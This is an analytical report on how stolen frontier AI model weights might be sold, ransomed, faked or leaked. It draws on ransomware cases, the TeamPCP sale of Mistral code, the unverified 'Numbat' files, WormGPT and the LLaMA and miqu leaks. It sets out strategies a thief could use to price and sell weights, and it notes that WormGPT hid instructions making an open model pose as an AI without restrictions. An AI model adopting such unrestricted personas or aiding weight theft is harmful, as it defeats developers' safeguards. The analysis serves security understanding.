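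The seller can also use prepayment, creating four tokens that have no value in themselves and selling them before releasing the file. Only the buyer left without a token has to buy the first copy at full price. The other four then get their copies for almost nothing, because two people are now selling. A token therefore saves its owner about $5 million, and because there are four tokens for five buyers, each buyer is willing to pay about that much for one. The seller earns as much as if resale were impossible. The scheme needs no contract, because after selling the tokens the seller still wants the last $5 million and can get it only by selling the file to the buyer without a token.

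All five buyers end up with the file in every row of the table. The thief's income ranges from almost nothing to $25 million, but the number of unwanted copies in circulation is the same.

### How stolen weights differ

Ali and colleagues make several assumptions that suit information in general better than stolen weights, including that people meet often. Criminals and governments negotiate slowly, and a frontier model loses its lead over free models within months, so a buyer loses more by waiting than in the theory. In the formula, a falling value has the same effect as a higher *r*. If a file loses about 63% of its value every four months, *r* is about 3, ignoring ordinary impatience. A buyer who meets each of two sellers once a month would then pay a sixth of the file's value, or $1.7 million for a $10 million file. With weekly meetings, the price would be closer to $500,000. The second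 sale of a stolen model might therefore still bring in a substantial sum, though much less than the first.

Many potential buyers cannot afford to run the model, but keeping and reselling the file takes only storage. Even a middleman with no use for the model can sell copies in competition with the thief.

The assumption most likely to fail is that buyers are willing to resell. In the theory, they lose nothing by reselling, because the information is worth just as much to them when others have it. Ali and colleagues leave out cases where sharing the information makes it less valuable to the seller, but mention earlier work by the economist Muto showing that such losses can deter resale. A government that bought a frontier model to get ahead of its rivals would have no reason to pass it on for a few million dollars. If no buyer resold, the thief would remain the only source and could charge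 each of the five buyers $5 million without using tokens.

These buyers also care most about having the only copy, and the thief can't promise them that. Suppose the file is worth $10 million to a government if no rival has it and $4 million if rivals do. Once the government has paid, the thief can make more money by selling to a rival. A government that expects this will bargain over the $4 million, and with equal bargaining power it will pay about $2 million instead of the $5 million it would pay for a guaranteed only copy. The thief would be better off if he could bind himself to sell only once.

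Prepayment doesn't work well for stolen weights either. Buyers have to know that the seller has the information, and anyone can sell worthless tokens and disappear. The tokens are also useless if the fifth buyer is a government that keeps its copy, because the thief is still the only seller and can charge the token holders again. Ali and colleagues suggest another version in which the seller divides the information into pieces that are useless on their own and sells each to a different buyer. This is possible in principle because a weights file is easy to split by layer, but the buyers would have to trust one another enough to put the pieces together.

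A thief would probably do best selling to a single buyer who wants the model for its own use and doesn't mind much if others get it. Otherwise the thief can use the model himself. Arrow called the original holder's own use "the only effective monopoly", but warned that the holder may not be able to exploit the information as well as others could. That limit applies to a criminal without data-centre chips, but not to a state with its own.

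### Selling the developer a promise

Extortion looks simpler than selling to an outside buyer, because the developer can confirm in minutes that the thief has the real file and may lose far more from its publication than any buyer would gain from a copy. In ordinary ransomware attacks, where criminals lock a victim's computers, part of the payment is for a key to unlock them, which the victim can test. A developer whose weights have been copied doesn't need a key, so it would be paying only for the thief's promise to delete the file or keep it private.

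Nobody has publicly described paying for the deletion of frontier weights, so the evidence comes from other kinds of stolen data. The closest thing to an outright purchase began in August 2021, when someone calling himself SubVirt offered personal data from the American phone company T-Mobile on RaidForums for six bitcoin, then about $270,000. Cox (2022) identified T-Mobile from dates in court records and reported that it had hired a firm to buy the data so that criminals wouldn't. An employee of the firm posed as an ordinary buyer and used the site's middleman to buy a sample for about $50,000 on 17 August and the full databases for about $150,000 five days later, on condition that SubVirt delete his copy.

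According to court records quoted by Cox, "it appears" the sellers went on trying to sell the data. T-Mobile didn't answer when Cox asked whether it knew of the payment. The middleman could ensure that the buyer got the real files and the seller got the money, but he couldn't ensure that the seller deleted the files. If he followed his usual procedure, he also received the files, so the firm would have had to worry about copies held by at least two people.

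In 2024 a ransomware group called BlackCat, or ALPHV, attacked Change Healthcare, a company that handles medical payments in the United States. The group relied on freelance hackers, known as affiliates, who broke into networks in return for 60 to 90% of any ransom. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that an affiliate called "Notchy" complained that the group had taken a $22 million payment and cut him out, and that he wrote that Change Healthcare's data was "still with us". Andrew Witty, the head of the parent company UnitedHealth, later told Congress that he had personally decided to pay, according to IBM's *Change Healthcare discloses USD 22M ransomware payment*.

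More than a month after the payment, a group called RansomHub listed the data on its own site. IBM reports that the group leaked at least some of the data and tried to extort more money. How RansomHub got the data is unclear. IBM calls the group a BlackCat affiliate. Comparitech's *After paying a $22M ransom to delete it* says this is likely but also mentions speculation that RansomHub had taken over BlackCat's operations.

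It is also unclear what the $22 million was for. According to Comparitech's headline, it paid for deletion, but *Data allegedly from Change Healthcare ransomware attack raises more questions than answers* relays a claim that the company received only a decryption key. If the payment was only for the key, nobody broke a promise to delete the data. Either way, the case shows that a victim can pay one criminal while another has the files. The affiliate claimed to have four terabytes of data, more than twice the size of Kimi K3's weights.

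The best evidence that stolen data is not reliably deleted comes from LockBit, which was one of the most active ransomware groups when Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners took over its systems in February 2024. According to the agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group*, some of the data they found belonged to victims who had paid a ransom. LockBit kept such data on its own servers or on file-sharing sites, according to *LockBit Locked down* by the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

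In May the National Crime Agency was more definite, stating in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* that LockBit "did not routinely delete stolen data" after a ransom was paid. It also described many cases in which the unlocking tools failed and victims got no help. At least 2,110 victims had negotiated with the gang to some degree. The headline of *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them* (2024) adds that even the affiliates didn't know the data had been kept. If that is right, some of the people who promised deletion may have believed it would happen.

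These cases don't show how often criminals break their promises to delete stolen data. The T-Mobile and Change Healthcare payments became notorious because the data resurfaced, while a thief who deletes everything leaves nothing to report. LockBit is better evidence because police examined its servers directly, so the finding didn't depend on data resurfacing. But "not routinely" allows for some deletions, and the announcements don't give the share of paying victims' data that the gang kept.

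They do show why more people make deletion less likely. If *k* people have copies and each deletes with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that no copy remains is

*dᵏ*

If three people each keep their word 80% of the time, the chance that all three do is only 51%. After a theft of model weights, the intruder, the gang that supplied the tools, and a middleman or a partner with the chips to run the model might each have a copy. The developer may know about only one of these holders.

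### The gang's reputation

Criminals who live off ransoms do have a reason to keep their promises. LockBit argued in its ransom notes that nobody would pay it in future if it didn't delete the data, Martin reports in *LockBit held victims’ data even after receiving ransom payments to delete it*. The gang had a large income to protect, having received more than $120 million in ransoms, or about $30 million a year over its four years of activity, according to the US Department of Justice's *US and UK disrupt LockBit ransomware variant*.

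The argument is good as far as it goes. A gang that cares only about money will keep a promise if

*B < qF*

where *B* is what it gains by breaking the promise, *F* is the future income it would lose if victims found out, and *q* is the chance that they find out. Publishing a paying victim's data makes *q* close to 1, so a busy gang should avoid it. But keeping a secret copy makes *q* very small. LockBit could hold on to the data for as long as nobody got into its servers, and still look reliable to the next victim. The two announcements by the National Crime Agency are consistent with this. They say that the gang kept data from paying victims, but not that it published or sold it.

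LockBit also lied about how it enforced its rules. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, the gang apologised, gave the hospital a free unlocking tool and said it had expelled him. The National Crime Agency found that he had stayed, built 127 more attacks and negotiated with victims 50 times. Outsiders could not check this, so the apology may have improved LockBit's reputation anyway.

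A secret copy is still dangerous because the gang's incentives can change. Once a group plans to shut down, *F* falls to almost nothing. Comparitech makes this point about BlackCat, which closed its leak site and offered its source code for $5 million shortly after the Change Healthcare attack. Affiliates can also fall out with their bosses, and another gang can break in or take over. A victim who pays relies on the gang's reputation for as long as the data could do harm, which may be decades for medical records.

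Reputation is also a weak constraint on someone who steals frontier weights, because only a few companies have such weights and the thief can't expect a long series of similar ransoms. A one-off intruder using a new alias would have little reputation to protect, unlike a ransomware gang with hundreds of other victims.

### Whether a developer should pay

Unlike medical records, model weights lose value quickly, which helps the developer. Suppose that free models will catch up with the stolen one in four months, and that the harm publication does in each month is proportional to the stolen model's remaining lead. By the same triangle calculation used for the value of a delayed theft, delaying publication by two months would prevent 75% of the harm. A gang's promise would therefore be quite valuable even if the gang kept it for only two months and never deleted the file.

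The developer could do better by paying in instalments, each due only after another month without publication. The gang would then lose the remaining payments if it published the weights, whatever its reputation. This arrangement is hypothetical, but unlike a payment for deletion, it depends on something the developer can see, namely whether the weights have been published.

It would not stop a secret sale, though. A government that bought a copy would not want to publish it, so the developer would keep paying while the model was already in use elsewhere. The payments might even make such a sale easier. Other buyers have trouble telling real weights from fakes, but they would know the file was real if they learned that the developer was paying. The thief could also use the payments to show that the developer is a good target for another demand.

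Paying an extortion demand can also be a crime if the recipient is under sanctions like those that Britain, the United States and Australia imposed on LockBit's leader in May 2024, which included asset freezes. A developer often won't know who is behind a demand, and so won't know whether paying is legal.

A small payment for a sample is easier to justify than a large one for deletion. If a company's own logs don't show what the intruders took, it might learn from a sample which version of the model they have, and perhaps how they got it. T-Mobile's agent paid about $50,000 for a sample, far less than the cost of training a frontier model. But a thief trying to prove the threat is real may well provide a sample for free.

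Paying for deletion is worthwhile only if the developer has good reason to think that one person has the only copy and will really destroy it. An insider the company has already identified might come close to meeting those conditions, since he would fear prosecution as well as want the payment. An anonymous gang offers no such assurance, and the developer can reasonably hope to buy at most a few months without publication.

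## What underground markets show about resale

There appears to be no public record of anyone buying stolen frontier weights. The closest case involves source code stolen from Mistral AI, a French company that makes both open-weight and closed-weight models. Hackers offered the code for $25,000 in May 2026, and in September someone offered what may have been the same files. Neither offer was for model weights, but a weight thief might also have to convince strangers that the goods were real and promise to sell to only one buyer, as these sellers did.

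### The first Mistral offer

The sellers called themselves TeamPCP. The group appeared in late 2025 and specialised in supply-chain attacks, in which hackers hide malicious code in free software and wait for companies to install it. The hidden code stole developers' passwords and access keys, which the group used to infect more software. The Australian Federal Police estimate that the group hit more than 1,000 organisations and stole over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data (Help Net Security, *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*, 2026).

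On 11 May 2026 the group infected TanStack, a collection of free tools for building websites, and through it reached a Mistral developer's device. Clubic reports that infected versions of some of Mistral's software packages were then available for 188 minutes that night. Mistral confirmed that intruders had briefly got into a code management system on 12 May. The Russian outlet CNews reports that the same attack reached two OpenAI employees' systems, which had access to a limited set of internal source code.

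The hackers told the website French Breaches that they had to copy Mistral's files quickly, before the company noticed and cancelled the stolen keys. The 5 gigabytes of code they claimed to have copied would take 40 seconds to transfer at one gigabit per second, while Kimi K3's weights would take about three and a half hours.

The offer appeared on a hacking forum around 14 May. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* describes about 450 repositories, or folders that each hold one project's code. Their names suggested tools for training and running models, along with work for customers. One name referred to a 2025 request for proposals involving the drug company Pfizer.

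TeamPCP wanted $25,000 for the Mistral files, promised to sell to only one buyer, and threatened to release them all for free if nobody bought them within a week. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the price was negotiable and that the group invited Mistral to buy the files too. CNews adds that the group promised to delete them if Mistral paid.

These terms conflict, because the threat of a free release gives Mistral a reason to pay but gives everyone else a reason to wait. The same would be true of model weights. Suppose a stolen model is four months ahead of the free ones and a buyer could run it immediately. By the triangle calculation used for delayed thefts, the buyer would lose about 11% of the model's value by waiting a week. A buyer who expected a free release in a week, and didn't mind others having the model, would therefore pay at most that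 much to get it early. Only a buyer who wanted to be the sole holder would pay much more.

TeamPCP included no samples in its forum post. It told buyers to check its identity from its earlier attacks and forum posts, so it was relying on its reputation in place of proof. Mistral's spokesperson later said the hackers had supplied an extract from one repository, containing code for managing customers, subscriptions and billing.

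Mistral's public confirmation of the breach probably helped the sellers, because buyers then knew there had been a theft. But Mistral also said the intruders had reached only non-critical repositories, and that its hosted services, user data and research environments were unaffected. A buyer who believed this would offer less. Mistral had an interest in playing down the loss, and outsiders can't check its statement without seeing the files.

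Clubic calls $25,000 a small sum for a company that has raised billions of euros. It comes to about $56 per repository. Mistral's competitors might learn something from the code, but using it would be a legal risk, and they would have to find the useful parts among 450 projects. The low price could also mean that TeamPCP wanted a quick sale, or that it agreed with Mistral about what the files were worth.

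The deadline passed around 19 or 20 May. It isn't publicly clear whether anyone bought the files or whether the group released them.

### The September offer

On 26 August Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. The men face 14 charges between them, and no court has ruled on the charges yet.

Three weeks later, a forum account called "mrwho" offered Mistral's "full source code" and claimed to have broken into the company again. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, dates the listing to 16 September and notes that the account was new and accepted payment only in Monero, a hard-to-trace cryptocurrency. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*, dates it to 17 September and reports that Mistral denied any intrusion.

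Mrwho may have broken in, been reselling the files from May, or had nothing to sell. Amir found that four repository names in the new listing matched those from May, and he suggested in his headline that the code "looks a lot like May's leak".

The matching names are weak evidence. TeamPCP had advertised its list in public, and Hackread alone printed 24 of the names, so a fraudster could easily have copied them. Someone who had broken into Mistral in September would also have found many of the same repositories, since companies don't usually rename their projects every few months. We would therefore expect a match in all three cases.

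Amir's article raises a better test, which is whether anything in the archive dates from after 12 May. Mistral's repositories use Git, which records every change to the code and its date. If mrwho was reselling the May files, the record should stop by the day of the theft. Changes from June or July would point to a second theft.

A seller could undermine the test by adding a few changes with false dates, because Git takes its dates from the programmer's own computer. Git also gives each change an identifier calculated from its contents, its date and the changes before it, so Mistral could catch the fake by looking up the identifier of a supposed July change in its own records. An outside buyer couldn't do this without access to those records.

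The other weakness is that a lack of later dates wouldn't rule out a second breach, because an intruder might have taken only old projects. But if the archive was really Mistral's full source code, some of it would surely have changed in four months.

Nobody appears to have published a result. A buyer would need at least part of the archive to run the test, and a seller with only the May files would have good reason to refuse to share it. Buyers therefore have to judge the offer mostly from what the seller tells them, which is consistent with Arrow's paradox.

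The test is even harder to apply to model weights, because a weights file doesn't usually include a dated history of its changes. A developer could compare the file with versions saved during training, but a buyer would have to judge the file's age from what the model knows and how well it performs.

### How many people had TeamPCP's files

Even if mrwho did have the May files, they may not have come from the people who stole them. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) quotes Google analyst Austin Larsen, who calls TeamPCP "a peer community of individually-skilled actors, with one clear center of gravity". Buyers have little reason to trust a promise of an exclusive sale from one member of such a group, because the others can still sell the same files.

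About a dozen people were in TeamPCP's internal chat, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). One was an undercover Google analyst who had joined in March and had access to the server where the group stored its stolen credentials. DCOD's *TeamPCP* (2026) reports that the main suspect also kept a backup of stolen data on a personal Google Drive account linked to his real email address.

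The group then lost control of the stolen data to a partner. It had trouble making money from its thefts, so it gave other criminals access to the data in return for a share of any ransoms. One of these partners, ShinyHunters, extorted victims and kept all the money. Pluto Security's *The Fall of TeamPCP* (2026) relays the journalist Brian Krebs's account that ShinyHunters later broke into TeamPCP, took internal conversations and stolen material, and passed some of it to police and researchers.

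After the split, TeamPCP moved its data to another server and expelled ShinyHunters and the Google analyst, according to Infobae's *Un analista de Google se infiltró en una gran banda de hackers* (2026). By then it was too late to recover what ShinyHunters had taken. Mistral's code is not listed among the copied material in any of these accounts, and most of them are about stolen credentials. But anyone who paid for an exclusive copy of TeamPCP's files would have been relying on all these people to keep it exclusive, including some who were already cheating one another.

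A second example is TeamPCP's sale of code from GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects. Flare, a company that monitors criminal forums, describes the sale in *Supply Chain Ransomware* (2026). On 19 May, TeamPCP offered about 4,000 of GitHub's private repositories, with bids starting at $50,000. GitHub confirmed the next day that intruders had reached roughly 3,800. TeamPCP then withdrew the offer and passed the files to another group, LAPSUS$, which listed them for $95,000.

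Both figures are asking prices, and Flare does not report that anyone paid either one. Flare takes the higher price as a sign of how valuable the files seemed, but the increase might simply reflect a better-known seller. A post quoted by Flare describes TeamPCP as good at obtaining material to sell and LAPSUS$ as good at selling it, because LAPSUS$ had its own website and contacts with buyers.

Flare took much of this from forum posts and says it doesn't know whether the two groups had a lasting partnership or made a single deal. It also attributes a September 2025 software worm to TeamPCP, but Charlie Eriksen, a researcher quoted by Help Net Security, says there is no sign that the group created it. The exact order of events and the prices are therefore somewhat uncertain.

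If the account is right, the thief needed a specialist seller even for files that any programmer could open, so someone who stole model weights would probably need one too.

### What the thieves earned

TeamPCP made little money. Larsen puts its income at a few tens of thousands of dollars, according to Mon Guide Finance. Pluto Security reports that the alleged leader claimed to have made about $20,000, although a defendant has good reason to give a low figure. One charge against him is for handling proceeds of crime worth at least $100,000. That sum may include money from other sources, or the police may disagree with Larsen's estimate.

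Even the highest of these figures is tiny compared with the cost of cleaning up after the attacks, which police put at hundreds of millions of dollars worldwide. A thief's income is a poor guide to the harm a theft does, so a low resale price wouldn't mean that weights are safe.

Only some of the reasons for the group's low income apply to model weights. Google told Amazon Web Services and Microsoft which credentials the group had, and those companies cancelled them before the hackers could use them. This was probably one of the most effective steps anyone took against the group. A developer can't cancel stolen weights in the same way, because cancelling works only on things like credentials, which are useful only while somebody else's computer accepts them.

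TeamPCP's other problem was that it relied on partners to turn thefts into money. In March it joined Vect, a ransomware group that promised to give every member of a criminal forum, about 300,000 people, the means to attack TeamPCP's victims. According to research cited by Flare, only two victims had appeared on Vect's website by 28 April, though other sources counted 25. A fault in Vect's software also permanently destroyed any file larger than about 131 kilobytes, so victims who knew this had little reason to pay for a decryption key.

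A weight thief would need a few very capable partners rather than hundreds of thousands. People who can run a frontier model are presumably rare among criminals who deal mainly in passwords and customer records. TeamPCP's experience suggests that such partners would also be hard to trust.

Stolen files can remain in criminals' hands even when they earn little money. In July 2026 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) advised TeamPCP's victims to treat stolen data and credentials as a lasting risk, because associated criminals would probably use them long after the first breach. This seems right for code, since old code can reveal weaknesses that still exist. The risk from stolen weights should fade sooner, as free models catch up.

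### Numbat

The Mistral sellers could at least point to a confirmed breach. In November 2026 an anonymous user published files and claimed they were Anthropic's weights, though no breach had been confirmed. The files were free, so this wasn't a sale, but it shows how hard it would be for a buyer to tell real weights from fakes.

The model was called "Numbat". The uploader described it as a copy of an unfinished model related to Claude Mythos, with about 14 trillion weights in 772 files totalling 7.72 terabytes. That would make it five times as large as Kimi K3. The uploader called the copy "mid-pretraining" but also said it came from step 1,830,000 of about 1,960,000, which is 93% of the way through. If the step count were accurate, the copy would lack only the last part of its basic training and the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

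The uploader offered four reasons to believe this, starting with the name. According to the uploader, the source code that Anthropic accidentally exposed in March 2026 contained a comment about removing a section "when we launch numbat". Even if the comment is real, thousands of people could have read it and copied the name.

The second reason was that the model's design matched what people would expect from Anthropic's next model. This doesn't help, because anyone making a fake would choose the expected design too. Numbat has 1,224 experts and uses 48 of them for each token, plus one that is always on. It also combines two methods of relating words to each other, as Kimi K3 does. Someone could have come up with this design from published work on open models.

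The other two reasons concerned the files themselves. The uploader pointed out that every number followed the rules of NVFP4, a format that stores each weight in 4 bits, and that the file sizes and contents agreed with one another. The sizes do fit. NVFP4 stores 16 weights in 8 bytes and adds one more byte to set their scale, so

*14 trillion × 9/16 byte ≈ 7.9 terabytes*

This is close to the 7.72 terabytes in the description, given that 14 trillion is a rounded figure. But files filled with random numbers in the same format would match just as well. The uploader's checks show that someone prepared the files carefully, but not that the model ever learned anything.

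The uploader also included two short commands as verification. One counts the tables of numbers in the first file, and the other reads the total size from an index. Neither runs the model, so tables of random numbers would pass both.

The obvious test is to run Numbat and see whether it can continue a piece of text. If its training is 93% complete, it should manage that, while random weights would produce gibberish. The test would be expensive but feasible. Just holding the weights would take at least 55 H200s or four machines with eight B300s each. Renting those four machines would cost about $216 an hour at Spheron's November prices, plus the cost of getting the code working.

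There may be tests that need less computing power. A trained model has a table of numbers that represent words, and the numbers for related words tend to be similar. If the first file included that table, a researcher could check for this pattern on an ordinary computer. Someone could fake the table by copying one from an open-weight model, but comparing it with the tables of well-known open models would probably expose the copying.

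Passing all these tests would show that the model is real, but not that it is Anthropic's. Anthropic could compare the files with its own, but it does not appear to have confirmed a match, and nobody else appears to have published a successful test of the whole model. The uploader refused to say where the files came from and asked people not to ask. Until someone produces better evidence, it is reasonable to treat the claim as unproven and probably false.

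Trying to settle the question would also be risky, because the uploader's instructions include a way of loading the model that runs the uploader's code on the user's computer. There is no evidence that this code is harmful, but people who are curious about stolen weights and have powerful computers would make good targets for a hacker. In the attack on Mistral, TeamPCP gave one of its malicious files a name that imitated a popular library for running AI models.

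Numbat also shows that fakes can be cheap to make. A seller of counterfeit weights needs only a plausible description and a large file, not a trained model, so a market in stolen weights could easily fill with what Akerlof called lemons, bad goods that buyers can't tell from good ones before paying.

### Ordinary models sold as criminal ones

Some sellers do better by renting out a real model and lying about which one it is. Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked source code of a paid "hacker AI" service called WormGPT and found that it contained the open-weight model Mistral-7B. According to Kommersant, the model had hidden instructions to pretend to be an AI without restrictions.

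The service's advertising promised automatic scanning of computers for ways in, and viruses that would rewrite themselves to avoid detection. Positive Technologies and ITMO found that neither feature existed. The service mostly repeated information already in public cybersecurity articles.

About 200 of more than 4,000 registered accounts had paid, or roughly 5%. Kommersant gives prices of $60 to $700 for services of this kind. If those prices applied to WormGPT and each customer paid once, the seller would have taken in between $12,000 and $140,000. Even the low end of that rough range is comparable to what TeamPCP's alleged leader says he earned, and the seller didn't have to steal the model.

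Nikita Pryamukhin of the security company Solar told the Russian newspaper Vedomosti that some customers may pay because they don't know that similar models are free. He also said that someone who has bought a tool for cyberattacks is unlikely to go to the police for a refund. People who buy fake weights are unlikely to go to the police either.

But some customers have good reason to buy, because a ready-made service saves beginners from having to run a model themselves or get around another model's safeguards. Oleg Skulkin of the security company BI.ZONE put standard subscriptions at $20 to $50 a month and the most expensive at $1,000. Vedomosti also cites a January 2026 report by the company Group-IB, which found at least three sellers with more than 1,000 customers between them.

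The study looked inside only one service, so it can't show how many of the others are frauds. Skulkin said sellers who advertise their own model have usually modified an open one, which may improve it for some purposes. Still, the evidence suggests that small-time criminals will pay modest sums for an AI they believe has no restrictions, and that many of them can't tell how good it is.

This is a discouraging market for someone with stolen frontier weights. The seller would have to charge enough to cover heavy computing costs, while competitors could make similar promises about a model that runs on a single chip. Skilled customers would notice the difference, but they are also the most able to run a good open-weight model themselves.

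### Stolen access at a discount

Criminals who want the best closed models can also buy stolen access to them. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reports that Google researchers found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. A top ChatGPT or Claude subscription can cost $200 a month, which a 97% discount would cut to $6.

A month's rent for one machine with eight B300s, about $39,000, would pay for 6,500 of those subscriptions. The two aren't equivalent, since a subscription limits how much one person can use the model, while a rented machine can serve many people at once. But a criminal who wants help writing a few programs doesn't need that much capacity.

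Developers look for stolen accounts and block them, so some sellers promise a free replacement if an account stops working. This warranty should work fairly well, because the customer notices immediately when an account fails and the seller wants more business. A seller of weights could similarly guarantee that the model runs, but not that nobody else has a copy.

Stolen accounts therefore take away many of the customers a weight thief might otherwise have. They give buyers access to the newest models at very low prices, without the chips or specialists needed to run stolen weights. Buyers can also switch to a better model when the developer releases one, while the owner of stolen weights still has the old one.

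Stolen accounts, though, come with the same developer restrictions as paid ones. The developer can also read what customers type and help the police trace them, so people who need secrecy would still have a reason to want the weights.

Google's researchers have also seen criminals and groups linked to governments break into companies' cloud servers, install their own AI models and leave the victims to pay for the computing. This crime makes stolen weights cheaper to use. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said one case involved a Chinese cyber-espionage group that had previously attacked the United States. LB.ua does not say which models the intruders installed, and they may all have been open-weight models.

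Running a frontier model on stolen computing would be harder than running a small one, because it needs at least one full server of data-centre chips, and the owner would probably notice that the chips were in use. But an intruder who managed it for even a few weeks could avoid most of the hardware bill. The buyer most likely to combine stolen weights with stolen computing is a well-organised espionage group, which would have little reason to advertise on a forum.

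## How leaked weights spread in public

A thief who can't find a buyer can still publish the weights, and anyone can then download them for free. At least three AI models have leaked publicly: NovelAI's image generator in 2022, Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model nicknamed "miqu" in 2024. All three are weak by today's standards, but outsiders could see what people did with them.

### How a file becomes permanent

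If someone puts a leaked file on an ordinary website, the owner can ask the company running the site to remove it. BitTorrent, a system for sharing large files directly between users, has no such company. The publisher's software cuts the file into pieces and runs each piece through a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of characters that changes completely if even one number in the data changes. The software then hashes the list of these strings. A stranger needs only the resulting 40-character string to find people who have the file and check that the pieces they send are unaltered.

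A downloader's software collects pieces from many people at once, throws away any that fail the check, and passes the good ones on to others. This makes sharing much faster than sending everyone a separate copy. The shortest possible time for *N* people to get a file of size *S* is the largest of these three:

*S/u*, *S/d* and *NS/(u + Nv)*

Here *u* is the original uploader's sending speed, and *d* and *v* are the speeds at which each downloader can receive and send. The uploader has to send at least one full copy, no one can receive faster than their connection allows, and everyone's combined sending capacity has to supply *N* copies.

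A torrent could deliver the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 to 100 downloaders in about three and a half days if the uploader sends 12.5 megabytes a second and each downloader can receive 50 and send 5. A website with the uploader's connection would need nearly five months. In the ideal case, the downloaders would have every piece between them after 35 hours, and the uploader could leave. An owner hoping to stop the torrent at its source would have to find the uploader before then. For LLaMA's 235 gigabytes, the same uploader would need to stay for only about five hours.

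Matching hashes prove that two copies are identical, but not where the first one came from. A torrent of Numbat, the supposed Anthropic model, would pass every hash check even if it contained random numbers. A host's block on a file's hash is also easy to get around, because converting the weights to a smaller format creates a new file with a new hash. The smaller file may suit most users better than the original.

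### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI is a paid service for generating stories and pictures. Intruders breached it on 6 October 2022, and its source code and image model were soon circulating in public. On 30 November GitHub published a takedown notice in which NovelAI's owner, Anlatan (2022), asked it to remove a repository called "ImageAI-4chan-lowvram-ver" and 23 forks, or linked copies.

The name refers to 4chan, an anonymous message board, and to low video memory, so this version was probably for people with modest graphics cards. Anlatan complained that the repository linked to its leaked software and contained some of its server code. It also said it had caught the same user distributing its model and code once before. Of the 23 forks, 16 have "NovelAI" in their names where the original has "ImageAI", so the user probably renamed the original, perhaps to make it harder for the company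 to find.

Much of Anlatan's notice targeted directions to the leaked software, so people who already had the links or files lost nothing when GitHub acted. The notice concerns repackaged copies of Anlatan's own software. Derivative models, which people make by further training or merging leaked weights, are easier to trace in the two language model leaks.

### LLaMA, March 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA*, a news summary from the time, reports that a torrent of the whole package appeared on 4chan a week later. The leaker did not have to break in, because Meta had sent them a personal download link. That link was in a download script included in the torrent, apparently left there by accident.

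A programmer, shawwn, noticed that the link still worked and wrote a script that used it. According to shawwn's updates in *llama-dl*, strangers could then download the leaked models from Meta's own servers for a few hours. An early version of the page, which shawwn later replaced, gives a download speed of about 200 megabytes a second, compared with 11 for the torrent. After Meta closed the link, shawwn copied the files to a commercial storage service and pointed the script there.

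Shawwn also showed that the new copy matched the torrent. When torrent software opened the folder of downloaded files, it began sharing them immediately, which meant every piece had passed its check. Other people could therefore use the copy without having to trust shawwn.

On 5 March shawwn quoted a user who was running the largest of the four models on a single graphics card rented for $1.50 an hour. The user had reduced each of its 65 billion weights to 8 bits so that the model would fit on the card.

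Meta didn't deny the leak. It defended its practice of sharing models with researchers and began sending takedown requests, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights. On 20 March, about two and a half weeks after the leak, Meta sent GitHub a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) against shawwn's repository. GitHub disabled the repository and its forks, 403 repositories in all.

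That figure doesn't count copies of LLaMA, because Shawwn's repository contained a script and some explanation, while the 235 gigabytes of weights were stored elsewhere. The notice didn't affect the torrent, and an independent server still has a copy of the repository.

New models followed quickly. Vicuna-13B, a chatbot built on the second-smallest LLaMA model, came out on 30 March. It shows how fast people can build on a model once they have the weights. But its developers were academics who could have obtained the weights with Meta's permission, so it doesn't show how much of that work depended on the leak.

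The same uncertainty affects the best-known military example. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some from institutions under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. The researchers adapted a Llama model into "ChatBIT", a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. Meta called any use of its models by the Chinese military unauthorised.

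People sometimes cite ChatBIT as a consequence of the 2023 leak, but it isn't clear which model the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang write that it was Llama 2 13B, released in February 2023, which can't be right because the model released that month was the original LLaMA. A later version of their article, Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, drops the date but still names Llama 2. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also names Llama 2, but cites the original LLaMA's paper and the amount of text that model was trained on. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) names Llama 2 with no such inconsistency.

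If the model was Llama 2, the researchers could have downloaded it, because Meta had made it public. If it was the original LLaMA, they might have used a leaked copy. ChatBIT is good evidence that licence terms don't stop a foreign military from using weights it can get, but it does little to show that China gained anything from the leak.

ChatBIT's value to the military is also uncertain. The researchers reported that it beat Vicuna-13B on military questions. But they had trained it further on only 100,000 military dialogues, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Reuters couldn't confirm what the model could do.

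### Miqu, January 2024

A user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unexplained model on Hugging Face on or about 28 January 2024, according to Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance*. An anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day. The Decoder reported that the model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model at the time, in most early tests by users, and came second only to GPT-4 in one test.

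Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's. According to VentureBeat, he said an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model in a compressed, watermarked form. Mistral had let the customer hold a copy, so even perfect security on Mistral's own systems would not have prevented the leak.

The upload page *miqu-1-70b*, by miqudev, lists three versions of the model, at 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. For a model with 70 billion weights, those sizes mean roughly 2.9, 4.7 and 5.6 bits per weight. At 16 bits per weight, the file would have been about 140 gigabytes. The leaker therefore published the model in sizes that hobbyists could handle.

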